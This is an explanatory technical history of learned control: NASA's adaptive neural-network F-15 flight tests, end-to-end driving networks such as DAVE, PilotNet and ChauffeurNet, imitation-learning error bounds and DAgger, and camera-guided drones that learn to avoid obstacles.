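### What the pilots reported

The team imitated two kinds of damage. In the first, the canards moved the wrong way as the angle of attack changed, which made the aircraft less stable. This changed A in the formula above. In the second, the left stabilator froze. The stabilators are the two movable halves of the horizontal tail, and they provide most of the control in both pitch and roll. The frozen stabilator changed B. Pulling the stick back now produced only half the usual pitching force and also rolled the aircraft, with an even larger response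 in roll than in pitch.

Two pilots flew with both kinds of failure at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. In one task they flew beside an F-18, holding the position from which its wingtip missile launcher lined up with its canopy. In the other they followed an F-18 through a 3 g turn and kept a gun sight on it. They rated the F-15's handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best, 10 is worst, and anything below 4 counts as Level 1. They also rated its tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections come too late and feed the motion they are supposed to stop.

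The network fairly clearly improved pitch control during the canard failure. When the canards moved half as far as usual and in the wrong direction, Pilot A's rating for precise formation flying worsened from 2 to 3, and the network brought it back to 2. Pilot B's rating worsened from 1.5 to 4 with the failure and improved to 2 with the network. But Pilot B rated large position changes in formation worse with the network, at 4 instead of 3, and found sideways control worse in the 3 g turn.

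With the frozen stabilator, the ratings for precise formation flying were much less favourable:

| Left stabilator | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at its normal position | A | 5, and 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Frozen at its normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 2° away | A | 3 | 2 |
| Frozen 2° away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 4° away | A | 3 | 3 |
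| Frozen 4° away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The project aimed to improve handling by one full level. Pilot A's rating change from 5 to 3 at the normal position would meet that goal, but he also gave a 3 without the network after more practice. Pilot B encountered roll oscillations both times he gave a 7.

The network did improve some things that the ratings don't show well. With the stabilator frozen 2 degrees away, Pilot A described the aircraft as less sluggish. Measurements from the same flight showed a faster pitch response and about 30% less unwanted roll when he moved the stick forwards or backwards.

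In the 3 g turn, the oscillations appeared mainly in pitch. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, Pilot B's oscillation rating worsened from 2 to 5 in pitch when the network was on, but improved from 2 to 1 in roll. Pilot A's rating for aiming after large position changes improved from 5 to 3 with the network, but he also noticed more oscillation. These mixed results, from only two pilots, make it hard to judge whether the network helped overall in this manoeuvre.

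### One useful weight and one that barely moved

Because the network was so small, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes could look for the weights that caused the roll oscillations. They put the recorded weights into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time.

The largest cause was a weight that fed the roll command into pitch. It had reached 0.33 on the flight with the stabilator frozen 2 degrees away. Setting it to zero in the model made the roll response look normal again, but worsened the unwanted pitching when the pilot moved the stick sideways, which the weight had been reducing.

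A better solution was to increase the size of the weight on the roll command itself. That weight had reached only −0.15, and moving it to the limit of −0.5 also restored the roll response, with no apparent drawback. The network did not reach this value because the roll errors during the task stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation, so learning had effectively stopped for that weight.

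The team had chosen the dead zone using a healthy aircraft, to keep the network from reacting to small errors. On the damaged aircraft, those small errors were the ones that needed correcting. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond to them, but would also have made the network more sensitive to errors that needed no correction.

### Pilots adapt too

Pilot A's ratings without the network differed between flights, which suggests a problem with the whole comparison. On his first flight with the frozen stabilator, he reported a "real huge PIO tendency" (pilot-induced oscillation), but he rated the same failure much better when he repeated the task on a later flight. The team had expected the failure to leave the network much more room for improvement.

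The pilots had learned to compensate by moving the stick diagonally without realising it, which cancelled much of the roll that a straight pull would have caused. The diagonal inputs made the pitch and roll signals rise and fall together, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suspected that this affected what the network learned. The network in turn changed the aircraft's response while the pilot was getting used to it. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, Pilot A found that the aircraft improved markedly after about 30 seconds of formation flying, when the network's weights had changed. Pilot B found the same configuration hard to rate in the 3 g turn because his rating kept changing during the task.

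Bomben and colleagues recommend using guest pilots who have not practised on smaller failures first. That would give a better idea of how a pilot copes in the first moments after real damage. The pilot and network would still interact, as they would in a real emergency.

The canard failure was milder in flight than in the simulator. For the stabilator frozen at its normal position, a standard formula applied to simulator data predicted pilot ratings between 6.5 and 7.7 without the network, but pilots flying in formation gave better ratings, between 3 and 6. The formula gave 8.4 when applied to flight measurements, so the error was probably mainly due to not accounting for how well pilots adapt. Bomben and colleagues also criticise the standard methods for building aircraft models because they leave out how pitch control surfaces affect roll and how roll control surfaces affect pitch.

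The team also reported that the controller needed a lot of tuning in the simulator, and acknowledged that this contradicts the promise of coping with unforeseen failures. An early version had handled failures very well, but mostly because its conventional part had high gains. When the team lowered those gains to avoid shaking the airframe, the controller relied much more on the network.

### More stability, but no settling point

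Bosworth later tested larger canard failures. He measured how close the aircraft was to instability from flights in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed. When the canards moved one and a half times as far as normal in the wrong direction, the pitch loop could have lost about 18% of its gain without the network before the aircraft became unstable, and about 44% with it.

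This is probably the best evidence for the second-generation network, because it does not depend on a pilot's rating. But the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated the stick test, and the weight on the pitch command hit its limit. The aircraft now matched the reference model better, but the higher gain left less margin against fast oscillations.

The update rule uses the tracking error but includes no measure of this margin, so it can keep raising the gain until the aircraft begins to oscillate. Bosworth suggested adding a measurement of the margin to the rule, or changing the reference model so that a damaged aircraft has a less demanding response to match.

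### Why a delay makes fast learning dangerous

Burken and colleagues found a related problem with one of the network's inputs, which contained U_dd, the PID correction. This correction and the learning signal Z both come from the tracking error, so they usually have the same sign, and their product is positive whether the aircraft rolls too far left or too far right. Swings in opposite directions therefore push the weight the same way instead of cancelling out, and each one increases the gain.

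Signals between the network's computer and the flight computer arrived four to five time steps late, or 0.05 to 0.0625 seconds, so every quick stick movement produced some tracking error that no weight could remove. The weight still grew in response to this error, which raised the gain and led to oscillation. The oscillation produced more error, which made the weight grow faster. Eventually the oscillation could continue after the pilot had stopped moving the stick.

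A much simpler loop shows why high gain and delay are a bad combination:

x′(t) = −k·x(t−τ)

Here x is an error, k is how strongly the controller corrects it, and τ is the delay. The controller responds to the error as it was τ seconds ago.

Suppose the delay is 0.0625 seconds and the error has been steady at 1 until the controller starts correcting it. With k = 16 per second, the error reaches zero after one delay, but the controller is still responding to old measurements, so it pushes the error to −0.5 before turning it around. Later swings shrink and die out. With k = 32, the first swing goes to −1.5, already larger than the original error, and later swings keep growing.

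At the stability boundary, an oscillation neither grows nor shrinks. For x = cos(ωt), the left side of the equation is −ω·sin(ωt) and the right side is −k·cos(ωt − ωτ). These are equal when ω = k and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. The loop is stable only when kτ is below this value. For a delay of 0.0625 seconds, k must be below about 25.

If a pilot in the loop takes 0.3 seconds to react, the total delay rises to 0.3625 seconds and the limit on k falls to about 4.3. Real pilots can anticipate the aircraft's motion, and the F-15 is far more complicated than this equation, but the example shows how a gain that is safe for the computer alone can be too high once a person is also correcting the error. Engineers can allow for the delay when they choose k for a conventional controller, but in the F-15, learning could raise the gain during the flight.

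### The revised network

For the next version, Generation 2a, the team replaced the PID correction in the network's inputs with the measured motion and the reference model's commands, which are less closely tied to the learning signal.

This made learning slower, so they had to raise the learning rate G. To keep that from causing trouble during aggressive manoeuvres, they reduced the rate whenever the inputs were large:

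Ĝ = G / (1 + bᵀRb)

Here b is the list of all inputs, and R sets how much each one counts. If bᵀRb is 3, the network learns at a quarter of its normal speed.

They also replaced the separate dead zones for each input with a single one for each axis. In the earlier version, some roll weights had kept changing while others received almost no signal. The new roll threshold was an error of 2 degrees per second. Another change let the yaw network learn from how far the aircraft was slipping sideways.

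Finally, they added weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. If that number were 0.999, a weight would lose half its value in about nine seconds if there were no new errors. Decay removes corrections that are no longer needed, but it also weakens useful ones until the error becomes large enough for the network to learn them again.

In flights with the left stabilator frozen at its normal position, the largest roll-rate error when banking from side to side was about 14 degrees per second without a network. The second-generation network did no better, while the revised version, Generation 2a, halved the error to 7. The average ratings for precise formation flying were 4 without a network, 5 with the second generation and 3 with Generation 2a. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data. The team made all the changes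 together, so these flights cannot show how much each one contributed.

NASA retired the F-15B in January 2009. That year it began the Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control project, which Emami and colleagues describe as a response to the F-15 system's difficult design work and unpredictable behaviour. NASA wanted adaptive control laws that were effective and more intuitive, and that engineers could verify thoroughly enough for safety-critical use.

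## End-to-end driving and the growth of small errors, 2003–2019

NASA's second-generation F-15 network had 23 weights, which changed during the flight. The driving networks that followed ALVINN had tens or hundreds of thousands, which stayed fixed while the vehicle drove. These networks were end-to-end, meaning that a single network turned camera images into steering, without separate programs to find the lane or plan a path. They coped with more varied surroundings than ALVINN had, but they too imitated a human driver, so they had the same trouble with mistakes that the driver never made. From 2010 on, researchers worked out how fast such mistakes can grow.

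### DAVE, a toy truck among trees

DAVE was a radio-controlled truck, 50 centimetres long, with two cameras behind its windscreen. Net-Scale Technologies, a small company, built it in 2003 and 2004 with Yann LeCun of New York University. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work. The truck had to drive straight ahead over unknown ground and steer around trees, rocks and walls. It was too small to carry a computer that could run its neural network, so it sent video by radio to a PC, which sent back steering commands ten times a second.

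The network in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, by LeCun, Muller and colleagues, took a colour image of 149 by 58 pixels from each of its two cameras. This gave it about 52,000 input values, compared with 960 for the smaller ALVINN networks. If every hidden unit had its own weight for every input, as in ALVINN, just five hidden units would need about 260,000 weights.

LeCun and colleagues instead used a convolutional network, in which each early unit receives only a small patch of the image and units of the same kind share weights, so that the network in effect applies one small filter at every position. Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004) illustrates this with a 14 × 14 pixel image and a 3 × 3 filter. The filter fits in 12 × 12 positions, giving 1,296 connections but only 9 weights. DAVE's six layers had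 3.15 million connections and about 72,000 weights. Sharing weights also reduces the training data needed, because a filter that responds to the edge of a tree trunk works wherever the trunk appears in the image.

The training examples came from a person who wore video goggles and steered with a joystick. The driver went straight unless an obstacle was close, and tried to turn at the same distance from each one. LeCun and colleagues trained the network on 95,000 pairs of images and tested it on 32,000 pairs from other runs. The network had two outputs, one for left and one for right. When the researchers sorted the steering into left, straight and right, the network's steering differed from the driver's on 35.8% of the test images.

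They warned that this figure was a poor guide to crashes. The network might pass a tree on the left where the driver had passed it on the right, or start the same turn a moment earlier, and both would count as errors. The score could also hide weaknesses. Net-Scale Technologies trained another network with one camera's image in place of both, which removed all stereo depth information. The share of correct answers fell only from 64.2% to 62.8%. But the team could set up scenes where avoiding obstacles required depth, and in those the one-camera network failed while the two-camera network coped.

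In the field, DAVE once drove a tight path between obstacles that a human driver could not repeat after several tries. However, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) reports that it crashed about every 20 metres on average in complex surroundings, or about every ten seconds at its usual speed of 2 metres per second.

Net-Scale Technologies also tried to improve the network with examples from its own driving. The network drove, and a person took over only when the truck was clearly heading for an obstacle. After retraining on these recordings, the truck drove straight and almost never tried to avoid anything. According to the team, the person had recorded a different steering angle only during the rare takeovers, so most of the examples taught the network to go straight. In a second attempt, the team trained the network only on the takeovers.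 This network drove better, but not as well as the one trained on ordinary human driving. Poor radio reception and a scratched windscreen may have contributed.

### Three cameras on a road car

Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, who had both worked on DAVE, joined the chip maker NVIDIA in 2015 and applied the idea to a full-size car. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a retrospective on the project, says that success was far from assured. In an early experiment, the team recorded video from the left, centre and right of a car and trained a network to tell which camera had taken each image. The network learned to do this, so a single image evidently contains enough information to show that a car has shifted sideways.

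Bojarski and colleagues' driving network received the image from one camera. Its first layer rescaled the pixel values by a fixed rule. Five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers followed, with about 250,000 weights in all. The network output 1/r, where r is the turning radius, because r becomes infinite when the car drives straight. Training reduced the squared difference between this output and the corresponding value from the driver's steering.

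By March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, by day and night and in rain, fog and snow. They used only the parts in which the driver stayed in a lane. They sampled ten images per second because a higher rate would mostly have added nearly identical images. They also included a higher proportion of curves than real roads have, so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight.

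Like Pomerleau, Bojarski and colleagues added images of a vehicle that had drifted off course, but some of theirs came directly from cameras. NVIDIA's recording car had three cameras, and the left and right ones captured what the centre camera would see if the car were too far to one side. For positions in between, and for a car pointing the wrong way, a program transformed the image from the nearest camera. It treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away, which distorted cars, poles and trees. The steering target for each such image would bring the car back to the right position and direction within two seconds. The sizes of the shifts followed a bell curve twice as wide as the one the team had measured for human drivers.

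After training, the network's first layers responded to the outline of the road, although nobody had marked a road in any image. Their response to a picture of a forest without a road was mostly noise.

### What 98% autonomy means

The team tested each network in a simulator before it drove a real car. The simulator played a recorded video, worked out where the network's steering would have taken the car, and shifted the next image to match. When the simulated car was more than one metre from the middle of the lane, the program counted an intervention and put the car back. The share of the time for which the network could drive was then

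autonomy = (1 − number of interventions × 6 seconds / total seconds) × 100

Six seconds is the assumed time a person would need to take control, re-centre the car and switch the network on again. Ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90%.

This test is closer to closed loop than a comparison with recorded steering, because the network has to correct its own drift. However, other cars in the video do not react. The simulator also shifted its images with the same method that had produced the training images, so the test could have missed the network's reliance on a shortcut like the smears in ALVINN's images. The one-metre limit is also generous, since a car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane is already 15 centimetres over the line when it is one metre off centre.

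On the road, Bojarski and colleagues measured the fraction of time the network steered. It was about 98% on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. That figure could mean one takeover every five minutes, if each lasted six seconds, or one every 25 minutes, if each lasted 30 seconds. It also counts a harmless drift towards the shoulder the same as a swerve towards oncoming traffic.

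The car also drove ten miles on a multi-lane highway without any interventions. At 60 miles per hour, that takes ten minutes. If interventions came at random and five minutes apart on average, about one in seven drives of this length would have none. The drive is therefore weak evidence that the network was more reliable on highways.

### How a rare mistake can ruin a long run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly a policy with a small error rate can perform in closed loop. Suppose a policy makes T decisions in a row and, in situations the expert gets into, chooses a different action from the expert's with an average probability of ε per decision. On recordings of the expert, it therefore makes Tε mistakes per run on average.

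When the policy drives, it follows the expert's path until its first mistake. From then on it may be in situations that never occurred in training, so in the worst case every later decision is bad as well. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 steps. If the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, the expected cost is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, this is about 50 bad steps. If errors did not compound, there would be 0.1.

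However, the chance of a mistake may differ from step to step. If ε is only an average, all the risk could fall on the first decision, which would then go wrong with a probability of 0.1. One run in ten would be bad from start to finish, for an average of 100 bad steps per run. Ross and Bagnell's bound allows for such cases. The extra cost is at most T²ε, so doubling the length of the drive can quadruple it.

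Some problems really do behave this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each answer as the input for the next. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

which comes to about 47 for the numbers above. The formula describes a sequence in which one mistake makes all later answers wrong until a second mistake happens to flip them back.

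The bound is a worst case, and many driving errors are less serious. A car that has learned to steer back towards the middle of the lane can recover from a small error within a few steps. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests reading T as the time over which one mistake can have consequences, which may be much shorter than the whole drive.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In this method the policy drives, and the expert supplies the correct action for every situation that the policy gets into. Written out, the algorithm is:

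1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form a mixed policy πᵢ that takes the expert's action a fraction βᵢ of the time and the learned policy's action the rest of the time.
3. Drive for T steps with πᵢ, as many times as needed.
4. For every situation s on these drives, record the action π\*(s) that the expert would have taken.
5. Add these pairs to D, and keep everything from earlier rounds.
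6. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on all of D.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that does best on validation data.

Usually β₁ is 1, so the expert does all the driving in the first round, and that round is ordinary imitation. In the simplest version, βᵢ is 0 from then on, and the learned policy drives alone. If the policy steers too close to the edge of the road, the expert's answers for those moments go into the dataset and show how to get back.

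DAVE's retraining had also used the network's own driving, but the person corrected the network only after taking over. DAgger records the expert's choice at every step and keeps older examples in the training set, so the policy can still handle those situations.

The cost now grows in proportion to T, which can be shown by replacing the policy with the expert one step at a time. The policy first drives all 1,000 steps, then the first 999 with the expert driving the last one, then 998, and so on down to zero. Each replacement leaves the cost unchanged if both would have chosen the same action. Otherwise it changes the cost by at most u, the most that one wrong action can add when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Adding up the T changes gives an extra cost of at most uTε. If the expert can always recover within five bad steps, the bound for ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000 is 0.5.

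In this formula, ε is the policy's error rate during its own driving, which is harder to keep low than its error rate on the expert's recordings. According to Bagnell, either the growing dataset becomes too varied for any available policy to fit well, or one of the learned policies drives nearly as well as the formula predicts. DAgger also cannot help with irreversible mistakes. If one wrong turn ends the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

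The proof assumes a training problem with one best solution and an error that falls steadily toward it, which is not true of neural networks. In theory, the number of rounds also has to grow roughly in proportion to T, but Ross and colleagues needed far fewer in practice. They trained a policy to steer a kart in a racing game from an image of 25 by 19 pixels, using a weighted sum of the pixel values instead of a neural network. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off. With ordinary imitation, it fell about three or four times per lap, according to Bagnell, and more laps by the expert did not help because they were all nearly alike. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never after 15.

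They also tested DAgger on a version of Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's exact state. The policy trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings did not show what to do when Mario was right next to it. DAgger's later rounds included these moments, and Mario traveled an average of about 3,000 units in stages about 4,250 units long.

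DAgger requires a lot of work from the expert, who has to give the right steering angle while the policy drives, using a wheel that has no effect on the car. The expert repeats this in each round, in situations they would never have got into themselves. Researchers also have to let the early, bad policies drive. In the game, the kart returned to the middle of the track after a fall, but tests with a real car or drone need a safety driver or an expendable vehicle. Researchers still soon used DAgger to fly a drone through a forest.

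### When plain imitation escapes the penalty

For years, the T²ε bound was the standard argument for asking the expert again. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the gap between DAgger and behaviour cloning (plain imitation) is smaller than the bound suggests. They accept the bound but point out that it takes the error per decision as given and does not account for how errors are spread over different runs.

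In a simplified case, there are 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is exactly the expert's, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Training discards every candidate that ever disagrees with the demonstrations. After 10,000 complete demonstrations, a candidate that would go wrong somewhere on 1% of runs has almost certainly been discarded. Ignoring constants, the remaining candidates go wrong on at most log(1,000)/10,000 of runs, or about 0.07%. A run that goes wrong can lose at most T steps, so for T = 1,000 the average loss is at most about 0.7 steps. Doubling the length of the runs doubles this limit instead of quadrupling it.

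The general result of Foster and colleagues rests on several assumptions:

- The set of policies that training can choose from includes the expert's own policy.
- The expert's choices are not random.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step. If it used separate ones, a demonstration of step 5 would teach it nothing about step 6, and the quadratic growth would return.
- Training uses the logarithmic loss, which rewards a policy for giving a high probability to the expert's actual actions.

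Under these conditions, they prove that DAgger cannot do better in general without further assumptions about the set of policies. They also find that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when experts act partly at random, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

Human drivers do not meet these conditions well. They do not always steer the same way when they see the same road, and a network of fixed size is unlikely to be able to reproduce a person's policy exactly. Bagnell had called the assumption that it can "generally far too strict". Foster and colleagues expect that plain imitation is unstable in practice and that asking the expert helps, but that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

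Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie reach a much more pessimistic result in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). A policy can match the expert exactly in Mario, which has only a few buttons, but a learned steering angle will nearly always be slightly off because it can take any value. The candidates in the simplified case above would then all disagree with the expert somewhere, so training could not discard the bad ones for disagreeing. The size of the difference and whether it grows would matter instead.

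The error of a policy trained to imitate an expert can provably grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the system by itself damps out disturbances and the expert's policy is smooth and not random. A good expert stays close to one path, so the demonstrations contain little information about how strongly to correct when the vehicle is beside it. A policy can therefore match the expert closely on the path and still learn a correction that moves the vehicle farther away from it.

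If such a policy makes every deviation 10% larger at each step, a deviation of one millimetre grows to 12 centimetres after 50 steps and almost 14 metres after 100. Better accuracy on the recordings helps little, since a deviation that starts at a tenth of a millimetre reaches the same size only about 24 steps later.

The proof applies to smooth, deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Policies that plan several actions at once or choose partly at random can avoid its result, and so can plain imitation if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough. NVIDIA's shifted images serve a similar purpose by adding examples from beside the path.

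Foster and colleagues assume that training can find a policy that agrees with the expert almost exactly, while Simchowitz and colleagues assume only that the actions are close. The second assumption fits steering better, but the exponential result describes the worst case. Foster and colleagues also tested a simulated walking robot, whose actions are continuous like steering, and found that the loss relative to the total reward did not increase with longer runs.

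### ChauffeurNet: synthetic mistakes at scale

Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, tested whether a very large number of human examples could make up for the lack of mistakes in them. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that plain imitation was still not good enough, even with 30 million examples, equivalent to about 60 days of non-stop driving, and an easier task than that of NVIDIA's network. Other software detected the road users and drew them on a map seen from above, together with the lanes, traffic lights and intended route. The network produced a path for the next few seconds, and a conventional controller followed it.

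Bansal and colleagues then added synthetic mistakes to the training data. They took a recorded path, moved the car sideways and turned it at a point in the middle, and fitted a smooth path through the new position that rejoined the original. The network received the first half as the car's past and learned to produce the second half. ALVINN's shifted images used the same idea, but moving the car on a map avoids the distortions of a shifted camera image.

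Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road. The recorded driver had never done this, so imitation alone did not penalize it more than any other error. The team added penalties for overlapping with other road users and for leaving the road, and switched off the imitation part of the training on some examples. In simulation, the full version could steer around a parked car where networks trained by plain imitation got stuck or hit it, and it also drove a real car. The method depends on people anticipating the right kinds of mistakes and penalties. DAgger avoids this by letting the policy make its own mistakes.

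### Inputs that give the answer away

More information can make a network trained by imitation perform worse. The DAVE team planned to give the network two consecutive images, which would have helped it judge distances from motion, but dropped the idea because two images also show how sharply the truck is turning. Drivers change their steering gradually, so the current turn predicts the next steering angle very well. LeCun and colleagues expected that a network trained this way would continue whatever turn it was in and drive the truck in circles.

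De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their example, the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a network trained on the recordings can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian in front of the car. It scores well on new recordings, where a human driver still switches the light on. When the network drives, nobody brakes first, so the light stays off and the network doesn't brake. If someone covers the dashboard in the recordings, the network has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead.

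The brake light is a shortcut feature, like the ditch beside ALVINN's dirt road, but it comes on because the driver brakes. That makes it more dangerous in closed loop, where the network's own output controls the light. The researchers confirmed the effect in simulated tasks and video games, where policies did worse when their input also included the previous action.

To address this problem, they trained one policy that could work with many different subsets of the inputs, then found the best subset by trying some of them out or asking the expert about selected situations. They could not tell from recordings alone which inputs mattered, because several subsets fitted the recordings about equally well. ChauffeurNet addressed the same problem more crudely, by leaving out the car's past motion in half of the training examples so that the network could not rely on continuing that motion.

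Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a related failure in a driving simulator, where their cars sometimes stopped and never started again. The network received the car's speed along with the camera image, and in the recordings a stationary car usually stays stationary for a while. At ten images per second, a 30-second wait at a red light gives 300 examples at zero speed, and the driver moves off only in the last few. A network that always keeps the car still at zero speed matches the driver on nearly all of them. Once it has stopped the car, the speed remains zero, so the car stays still even when the light turns green.

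Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem. More recordings of the same kind do not remove it, because they contain the same long waits. They added another output that estimated the car's speed from the image alone, which pushed the network to learn visual cues about whether the car should be moving, such as the traffic light or the car ahead. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They also found that networks trained on the same data could drive quite differently depending on their random starting weights, so a good result from one training run did not guarantee a good result from the next.

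## Drones that steer by camera, since 2013

A driving network has a road to follow, and a safety driver can take over when it fails. A small drone in a forest has no road to follow, can crash into a tree after one wrong turn, and can't carry much. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) flew a quadrotor that weighed 420 grams. It was too small to carry radar, and a laser scanner or depth camera would have added weight and drained the battery. Its ordinary camera was light but did not measure distance, and the resolution was so low that small branches often did not show up.

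In all the systems described here, the learned part handled only guidance. The early systems used hobby drones whose built-in autopilots kept them stable and accepted commands such as a sideways speed or turn rate. In the later, faster systems, the network chose a short path or a desired acceleration, and a conventional controller tilted the drone to follow it.

### A pilot's corrections among trees

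Ross and colleagues' program measured features of each image, such as edges, texture and apparent motion, and multiplied them by learned weights to get a sideways speed, while the drone flew forward at a fixed speed and height. The program did not use a neural network, but it belongs in this history because they used it to test DAgger on a real aircraft. In DAgger, an expert labels the situations that a policy's own actions lead to.

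The pilot avoided trees early, so his own flights contained none of the hard turns that the learned policy needed when it got too close. In the later rounds, he supplied these turns on a joystick that did not control the drone.

He found this difficult because he could not see the effect of his commands. He often turned too hard, and he reacted late when the drone did something unexpected. The researchers added a line on his screen that showed roughly where his command would take the drone, and let him label the video afterwards at a third of normal speed. He also took over when a crash looked likely, so the training data lacked some situations that DAgger would ideally include.

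After three rounds of training, the drone flew about 50 metres between failures at 1 metre per second in a park with one tree per 12 by 12 metres. The pilot had flown more than 220 metres there without hitting a tree. In a forest with one tree per 3 by 3 metres, at 1.5 metres per second, the drone flew about 40 metres between failures and the pilot about 80. The drone used in the forest had a sharper camera, which probably helped. The final tests covered only 800 metres in the park and 400 metres in the forest, so each average is based on few failures.

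In the park, 29% of failures involved obstacles outside the camera's view, and 32% involved branches, leaves and other things that were hard to see. In a typical failure of the first kind, the drone turned away from one tree, another came into view, and it turned back into the first, which the camera could no longer see. More corrections from the pilot could not solve this, because the policy had no memory of the first tree. *Vision and Learning for Deliberative Monocular Cluttered Flight* (2014), from the same group, calls such control myopic and adds a planner that compares several paths ahead.

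The learned policy flew 100 metres without crashing in a separate part of the park. However, the group's *Learning Transferable Policies for Monocular Reactive MAV Control* (2016) reports that the method did not transfer smoothly to new environments.

### Three cameras on a hiker's head

Giusti, Guzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Visual Perception of Forest Trails*, collected training examples without a pilot. A hiker walked forest trails in Switzerland with three cameras on a headband, one pointing straight ahead and the others 30 degrees to the left and right (*Lost in the woods?*, Science News Explores). As long as he looked along the trail, nobody had to label the images. The right-hand camera recorded what a drone would see if it pointed 30 degrees too far right, so the correct answer for all its images was to turn left.

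The network learned to sort images into left, straight and right about as accurately as people given the same task. Like the side cameras on NVIDIA's car, the headband captured what steering errors would look like without anyone having to make them. But its three cameras were in almost the same place, so they captured the view from a drone pointing the wrong way, not from one that had drifted a metre off the trail. Giusti and colleagues also flew a quadrotor on trails that were not in the training data, but they called those results preliminary.

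### Learning from collisions

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) crashed a cheap drone with a protective hull 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments. This gave them examples of collisions, which careful pilots never provide. Over 40 hours of flying, the drone repeatedly flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point.

The accelerometer recorded the moment of each impact. A program labelled the first part of each flight as safe to continue and the last part as unsafe, and discarded the middle. The network learned to predict from an image whether it was safe to fly straight ahead. After training on the random flights, it steered the drone to collect more crashes, which now happened only where it failed. This resembles DAgger, except that the labels come from collisions instead of an expert.

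Gandhi and colleagues used a network that only estimated whether it was safe to fly straight ahead. To steer the drone, they ran the network on the whole image and then on the left and right parts separately. If the whole image looked safe, the drone flew forward and turned at a rate proportional to P(right) − P(left), the difference between the safety estimates for the two sides. Otherwise it stopped and turned towards the safer side until the way ahead looked clear.

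They compared the network with a program that steered by estimated depth and with people who saw only the drone's camera image. The distances are averages over five flights:

| Test area | Network | Depth program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight hallway | 115 m | 25 m | 96 m |
| Hallway with chairs | 87 m | 26 m | 69 m |
| Office floor (also used in training) | 54 m | 14 m | 100 m |
| Building entrance (also used in training) | 42 m | 13 m | 120 m |
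| Corridor with a glass door | 28 m | 3 m | 84 m |
| Hall with right-angle turns | 22 m | 12 m | 71 m |

The network flew farther than people in the two hallways, but people flew about two to three times as far as the network everywhere else. The depth program did badly near glass because it estimated the distance to whatever was behind the glass. The network had hit glass during training and may have learned to recognise it.

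The yes-or-no labels discard information about how far away a collision is. *Collision Replay* (2021) compared networks trained on such labels with one trained to estimate the distance to a collision in more detail. The network trained on distance was slightly better even at the yes-or-no question, though the networks were tested on images, not in flight. *NAVREN-RL* (2018) trained a drone by trial and error while avoiding real impacts. After a "virtual crash", the drone reversed its last movement until it was far enough from the obstacle to start again.

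In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained their network on simulated collisions. They built furnished hallways with random lighting and wall textures, including wood, metal, carpet and stone. The hallways did not look realistic, but they reasoned that a network trained on such varied walls would learn to rely on the shape of the space and treat a real wall as one more variation.

The network divided its view into a grid of 41 by 41 squares, each representing a direction of flight. It first learned which directions were clear for one metre. Reinforcement learning then refined the network, because a direction that is clear for one metre can still lead to a dead end. From each training position, the simulator tried all 1,681 directions, continued each flight for a few steps, and scored the flight by its distance from obstacles.

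In a real building at Berkeley, the network flew 164 metres with 6 collisions, about 27 metres per collision. The version without reinforcement learning had 13 collisions over nearly the same distance. In a building with narrower hallways, glossy walls and stronger air currents, the full version averaged 14 metres per collision. On another flight, the drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind it, because no simulated hallway had contained anything like it.

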